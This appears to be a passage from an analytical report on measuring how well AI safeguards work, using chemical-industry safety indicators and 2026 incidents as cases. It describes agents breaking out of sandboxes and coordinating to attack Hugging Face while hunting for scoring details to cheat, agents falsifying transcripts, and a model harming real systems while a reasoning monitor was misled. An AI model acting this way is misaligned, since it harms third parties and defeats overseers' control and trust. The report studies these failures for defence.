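The large developers also publish system cards, which describe a model and how it was tested before release. A system card can show that a safeguard passed those tests, but not whether it was still switched on six months later, which a leading indicator would track. Risk reports and posts about monitoring come closer to providing that information because they cover systems already in use.

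| Control | Leading half | Lagging half | What seems to be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse classifiers | Programmes of attack tests | Case studies of misuse; numbers of overturned bans | The share of traffic covered; the rate of missed misuse |
| Permission and network limits | Descriptions of the limits | Accounts of individual incidents | The share of limits checked; failures per test or demand |
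| Monitoring with human review | Statements of coverage; audits and tests of the monitor | Findings from monitoring; response times in single incidents | A regular figure for coverage, on-time review and missed breaches |
| Approval of changes | Descriptions of reviews before deployment | Occasional disclosures | The share of changes retested; the number that weakened a safeguard |

#### Misuse classifiers

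In a May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic promised to keep monitoring whether its protections were sufficient. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) provides some evidence of regular testing. It describes an automated system for attacking the company's biological weapons classifiers, which Anthropic compared with the results of its bug bounties between April and September 2026. A customer can tell from this that testing took place, but a leading indicator would also show how much of the planned testing Anthropic did each month.

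The lagging evidence is mostly descriptions of individual cases. In September 2026, Anthropic published a threat intelligence report on cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). These cases help other companies recognise similar attacks, but they can't be used to show whether misuse is becoming more common, because Anthropic chose which ones to describe.

Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* does give regular figures. In the first half of 2026, banned users made 398,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, about one for every nine appeals. The count of overturned bans is a lagging indicator for a different outcome, wrongful bans rather than missed misuse. It would still be useful next to a count of missed misuse, because a developer can reduce either number by letting the other rise.

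#### Permissions and changes

Much of the published information on permission limits is about whether a control exists. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found documentation of sandboxing, which isolates an agent from other systems, for nine of the 30 agents, though the other 21 may have it too. Documentation of a sandbox, like a yes to the OECD's question about overfill protection, doesn't show whether the control works.

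Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has sections on sandboxing, reviews of changes to its code, and reviews of models before staff use them internally. A company with such processes could calculate the matching leading indicators fairly easily, because it must already record which changes people have reviewed.

Large totals can be hard to interpret. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that by December 2026 Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number could be high because the systems had many weaknesses or because AI tools had become very good at finding them. Chemical companies stopped using the number of audit findings as an indicator for similar reasons. The share of serious issues fixed on time would be easier to judge.

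#### Monitoring

Monitoring is the control for which developers come closest to publishing both a leading and a lagging indicator. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's audits of internal traffic, its tests on recorded incidents, and what its monitors have found. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the company now monitors all internal use of its coding agent, Codex, and all training runs of a certain type for its most advanced models.

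Business Today also gives response times for one incident in September. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. That is a good result, but the insurance company's indicator would count every serious alert, including those that nobody began to review in time.

OpenAI also has a source of data for the lagging indicator. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the company further reviews a random 5% of the activity that passes its first screening. The share of that sample with problems would estimate how much the first screening misses.

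In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic says it has extended monitoring after the event to "most other forms" of internal work by its advanced agents, which could mean 55% or 95%. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that the company acknowledged in an October stock market filing that its monitoring doesn't cover every internal and external deployment. If Anthropic published the percentage covered for each type of use every quarter, readers could see whether the gap was closing.

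Reports of models behaving in ways their developer didn't intend can provide lagging evidence. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out how the company will disclose such cases, and the company published six reports in September 2026. Each report would support an indicator better if it also identified which control failed and whether that control's leading indicators had been good at the time.

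#### Who checks the figures

Nearly all this information comes from the companies themselves, and outside reviewers have had limited access. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed one section of Anthropic's August report. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact their review (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expect different terms in future.

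A reviewer who sees only the report can check its reasoning, but not whether its figures are right. To verify a pair of indicators, the reviewer would need to compare the classifiers' log with an independent count of traffic, or reread some of the sessions that staff had marked as harmless. The insurance company can do both for its own monitoring. For classifiers that run on the developer's computers, it has to rely on the developer or on someone the developer gives access to.

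## Where does the method fit AI controls badly?

HSE's guide assumes that a plant's controls deteriorate over time and that a major accident usually requires defects in several of them at once. The method also relies on people noticing failures, on tests that resemble real demands, and on a plant that changes slowly enough for its indicators to stay relevant. AI controls meet some of these conditions better than others, although they are much easier to measure than the controls at a chemical plant.

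### What is easier to measure

A high-level alarm on a tank may have to act once in ten years, but a misuse classifier checks every request, so a company can soon collect enough data to calculate its failure rate. Computers also record most of what an AI system does. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three serious incidents by the day after the review started.

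AI controls can also be tested much faster. A site that tests an alarm every three months would need 75 years to complete the 300 failure-free tests needed to show a failure rate below 1%. A company could run 3,000 automated attacks on a classifier in far less time. If the classifier blocked them all, its failure rate would likely be below about 0.1%, though only for attacks like the ones in the test.

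Developers can also replay an incident, which the operators of a fuel depot can't do. Anthropic restarted its models from chosen points in the records of its incidents, changed the evidence the models received and compared what they did next. It also tested its newer safeguards on the records to see which would have caught the problem. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into another company. But OpenAI expanded that monitoring after the incident, so this is weak evidence about how well it will catch a different kind of incident.

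### What happened in 2026

#### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It had cut the agents off from the internet, but they got out through a flaw in a shared service that supplied them with software packages. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

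Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were exchanging messages through the package service. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the test was scored, so that they could cheat.

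Warning signs had been appearing for weeks. On 26 May, agents in training reached the internet through the same service, and an internal team noticed around that time. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. The on-call staff traced it to the test but advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

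#### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, and Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during exercises that were meant to be offline. A misconfiguration at an outside testing company had left the internet connection open, so the models did not have to defeat any isolation. Neither company knew the connection was open. Anthropic first reported three incidents, then found a fourth, from January 2026, in records that its first search had missed.

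#### OpenAI's September pause

In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after models took unexpected actions during training. Business Today's account of one incident that month suggests that OpenAI was responding much faster than in July.

#### Which indicators could have turned red

None of these incidents arose in an ordinary customer deployment. The closest was the gap in Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers, which affected live conversations with contractors.

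| Incident | Where it arose | What a routine check could have counted | What it would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Testing, after similar behaviour in training | Connections from sealed environments to the internet | Agents organising themselves through a package service |
| Claude models attack real organisations | Testing | Test environments with an open internet connection | Models treating real systems as part of a simulation |
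| OpenAI's September pause | Training | Breaches of limits; time taken to review alerts | A way round the limits that nobody had tried |
| Anthropic's classifiers switched off | Live use by contractors | Share of traffic passing through the classifiers | Any channel missing from the list |

Anthropic's open connection is a plain control failure, and HSE's method suits it well. The leading indicator would be the percentage of test environments checked for internet access before use, and the lagging indicator would be the number found with an open connection. To check, a technician only has to try to reach an outside address. This could have turned the lagging indicator red in January, before a model had attacked anyone. Anthropic accepts that checking the connections beforehand would have helped, and now asks its testing partners to do so before every evaluation.

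At OpenAI, a count of isolation breaches would have been red from 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. People inside the company had much of the information, but its incident response leaders still did not understand the significance of the agents' messages in early July. With a tolerance of zero, the first unauthorised connection would have been reported to senior managers, but they would still have had to stop the tests.

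OpenAI could also have used a leading indicator that measured the share of tasks someone had confirmed were solvable. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents that could not find a proper solution looked for other ways to pass. But a team would have chosen this indicator only if it already knew that impossible tasks encouraged agents to break out. OpenAI had one clue on 8 May, when an agent with an impossible task tried to get onto the internet.

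The cooperation between agents was harder to anticipate. Like the abnormally cold equipment at Longford, it was a warning for staff to report and investigate rather than count. Once investigators understand such behaviour, they can add it to the indicators.

Isolation checks would also have missed an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported in August. Its testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. An indicator for that test would have to count actions outside the permitted scope, which is harder than checking whether a connection is open.

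### Do the controls decay gradually?

Some AI controls deteriorate over time. Staff can add permissions to an agent over months without removing any, and reviewers can become careless. Anthropic found that people had wrongly dismissed some of its automated warnings about faulty training environments, which left those environments in use. Checking a sample of dismissed warnings each month would reveal that kind of decline.

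Behaviour can also worsen gradually during training. OpenAI reviewed the records of a training run behind the model mainly responsible for the attack and found that attempts to probe systems outside the task had increased as training went on. An indicator could have shown this trend, but OpenAI knew what to look for only after the attack.

Other controls fail all at once, as when someone switches off a classifier. A control can also stop working without changing, because someone has found a way round it. After OpenAI put its rebuilt package service online on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. About 35 hours after those attempts, agents reached the internet by exploiting a different flaw. A test on the afternoon of 6 July would have passed, and a monthly report would have shown the control as working throughout the attack.

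A person trying to misuse an AI system can learn which requests the classifiers block and try something else, whereas corrosion doesn't adapt to an inspection programme. If a company repeats the same attack tests every month, its engineers will fix those weaknesses and the results will improve, even if new attacks succeed as often as before. The company should keep the old tests, which show whether an update has reopened a weakness, but report the results of new attacks separately.

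Some of the new attacks should come from outsiders. Anthropic says testing by American and British government bodies has materially improved its safeguards. OpenAI plans to use its own models to keep attacking its research systems. A useful lagging indicator would be the number of new attack methods that succeeded, reported alongside the hours spent looking for them, because finding fewer could mean less effort.

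AI controls also need a faster response. Under HSE's method, an indicator that goes outside its tolerance is reported to managers. That may be enough for a backlog of repairs, but not for an agent that is already attacking another company. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It is also working on a system to stop a test automatically if nobody answers. A company can report these stops to senior managers afterwards.

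### Does anyone notice the failures?

People at a fuel depot will usually notice a large spill, but successful misuse of an AI system may leave no sign, because the person who got the harmful answer has no reason to complain. The victims of an attack may not know about it either. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations in its first set of incidents, and neither had detected the intrusion.

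In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar wrote that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The criticism is fair for the monitoring Anthropic had at the time, because the company began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure. The January incident, which Anthropic found later, had gone unnoticed for at least six months.

The classifier gap was even harder to see. The Next Web reports that one setting turned off both the blocking and the logging, so a lagging indicator based on the classifiers' log would have stayed at zero. About 50,000 people had access to the unprotected models, and they generated roughly 133 million exchanges. Anthropic could check for misuse later only because the original conversations still existed. A model searched them and flagged 1,197 as high risk, most of which came from the company's own teams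 or from deliberate attack tests. Staff read the other 62, as well as 30 of the attack tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

#### Random samples and targeted searches

Sampled audits work well for frequent failures, like the breaches that the insurance company's monitor missed in the invented example, but badly for rare ones. The first three incidents that Anthropic found involved six of its 141,006 test runs. A random 5% sample would have had about a 26% chance of including at least one of those six runs.

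A company looking for rare failures should therefore review the records most likely to contain them. When Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, an initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding all four is encouraging but proves little about how many incidents the search would miss. A search that detects only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search. A company can get better evidence by adding artificial breaches to the records without telling the reviewers which they are. If it adds 60 varied examples and the reviewers find them all, they probably miss fewer than 5% of breaches like those.

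#### Reports from outside

Outsiders sometimes notice problems that a company's monitoring misses. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained unauthorised access to its models. Anthropic closed the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it had been open for several weeks. The incident record should include both the date the problem began and the date of the first warning, so that a fast response doesn't hide slow detection.

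The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. This would give companies more lagging events to learn from, including those at other companies.

#### Can the logs be trusted?

Automatic records are an advantage only if the agent can't change them. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately used, so the two organisations may be describing different records. Either way, a company should compare an agent's transcript with network logs kept on a system the agent can't reach.

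### Do the tests resemble real demands?

Unlike a tank alarm, an AI model may behave differently if its instructions or surroundings suggest that it is being tested.

Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation with no internet access. During one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. The model repeatedly stated in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. Anthropic at first took these statements largely at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted the evidence in a biased way.

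Anthropic then built a simulated version of the incident. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the test can't show whether they would have stopped if the targets had been real.

Test results can mislead in either direction. A model might behave well because it recognises a test, or do something harmful because it treats the consequences as imaginary. Anthropic's audits before release had not shown that Mythos 5 could behave so badly. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signs about whether it was real and no permitted way to solve it.

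The safeguards also differ between testing and deployment. OpenAI ran its tests without the classifiers it uses for customers, to find out what the models could do. In a later experiment, it found that adding ChatGPT's instructions and software could make the models more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task. These are the company's own early results, but they show why a failure rate from a research test may not apply to a product.

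Companies can measure how realistic their tests are. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a "realism win rate", which measures how easily a judge can tell records of an automated audit from real interactions. The insurance company could use this as a leading indicator for its attack tests. A good score would not prove that the agent couldn't recognise a test, since the agent might notice signs that the judge missed.

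The insurance company could also place harmless test cases in ordinary work, such as a customer email with a hidden instruction to send a fictional record to an address the company controls. If the agent obeys more often in these cases than in the scheduled tests, the scheduled tests are probably too easy or too obvious.

### Do the barriers fail independently?

Reason's model of several barriers is reassuring only if one fault is unlikely to open a hole in all of them. OpenAI's package service supplied the agents with software, carried their messages and gave them a way onto the internet. Many tasks also shared the same login details for it. In Anthropic's classifier gap, one setting disabled both a control and the records that would have shown that the control had failed.

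Separate pairs of indicators can miss this problem almost completely. Suppose three controls each fail to stop 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. If a shared fault also disables all three for 1% of attacks, about 11 in 1,000 get through, but each control's own failure rate rises only from 10% to about 11%. A manager tracking each indicator separately would probably dismiss that rise as chance.

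A control can also fail for the same reason as the model it monitors. When Anthropic tested its safeguards on the records of its incidents, the ones that block actions in real time did well. But a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's mistaken argument that the environment was simulated also misled the monitor.

The company therefore needs an indicator for the controls as a group. It could run each attack test against all the controls together and count how many attacks get past two or more. It could also switch off one control at a time in a copy of the system and check whether the others still stop the attack. Chemical plant operators would rarely risk this with live safety equipment, but an AI company can do it safely if the copy has no access to real data or the internet.

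Tests won't reveal every shared weakness, so engineers should also list the accounts, services and settings that more than one control depends on, then check each one directly. At least one control should use different evidence from the rest. A limit on network connections, for instance, doesn't depend on how the agent explains its actions.

### Does the system change slowly?

HSE suggests checking every few years whether the indicators still cover a company's main risks, which is much too slow for AI. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing new training environments faster than it could vet them. It stopped changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults.

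The list of accident scenarios can go out of date too. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not treat the contractors' platforms as a source of risk, although the classifiers on them had been off for months. A company should repeat Step 2 whenever it adds a group of users, a tool or a supplier.

A new model can also weaken the evidence behind a control that hasn't changed. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor. If the insurance company adopted a model with the same problem, its monitor could still cover 99.5% of sessions, and staff could still review the alerts on time. There might be fewer alerts, because the model's reasoning would contain fewer signs of what it was doing. The figures would look as good as before, or better, while the monitor missed more breaches.

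Training faults can have a similar effect. Anthropic tries to avoid training on models' reasoning because this could teach a model to hide how it actually reasons, but it found that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its runs. The number of runs with this fault would be a useful lagging indicator for the developer's change process. A customer can't count these runs, so it would have to ask the developer for the figure.

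Before the insurance company switches models, it should run the same set of artificial breaches with both and compare how many the monitor catches. If the monitor catches 90 out of 100 with the old model and 70 with the new one, the drop is very unlikely to be chance. A drop from 90 to 85 could easily be chance, so the company would need more tests. If the drop is real, the company can keep the old model, improve the monitor or take away some of the new agent's permissions.

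The team should also repeat Steps 3 and 4 for each control, because the new model may need different leading indicators. If the new model's reasoning is no longer informative, the team could instead measure the share of actions checked against network and account records. Managers should mark the change of model on every trend chart.
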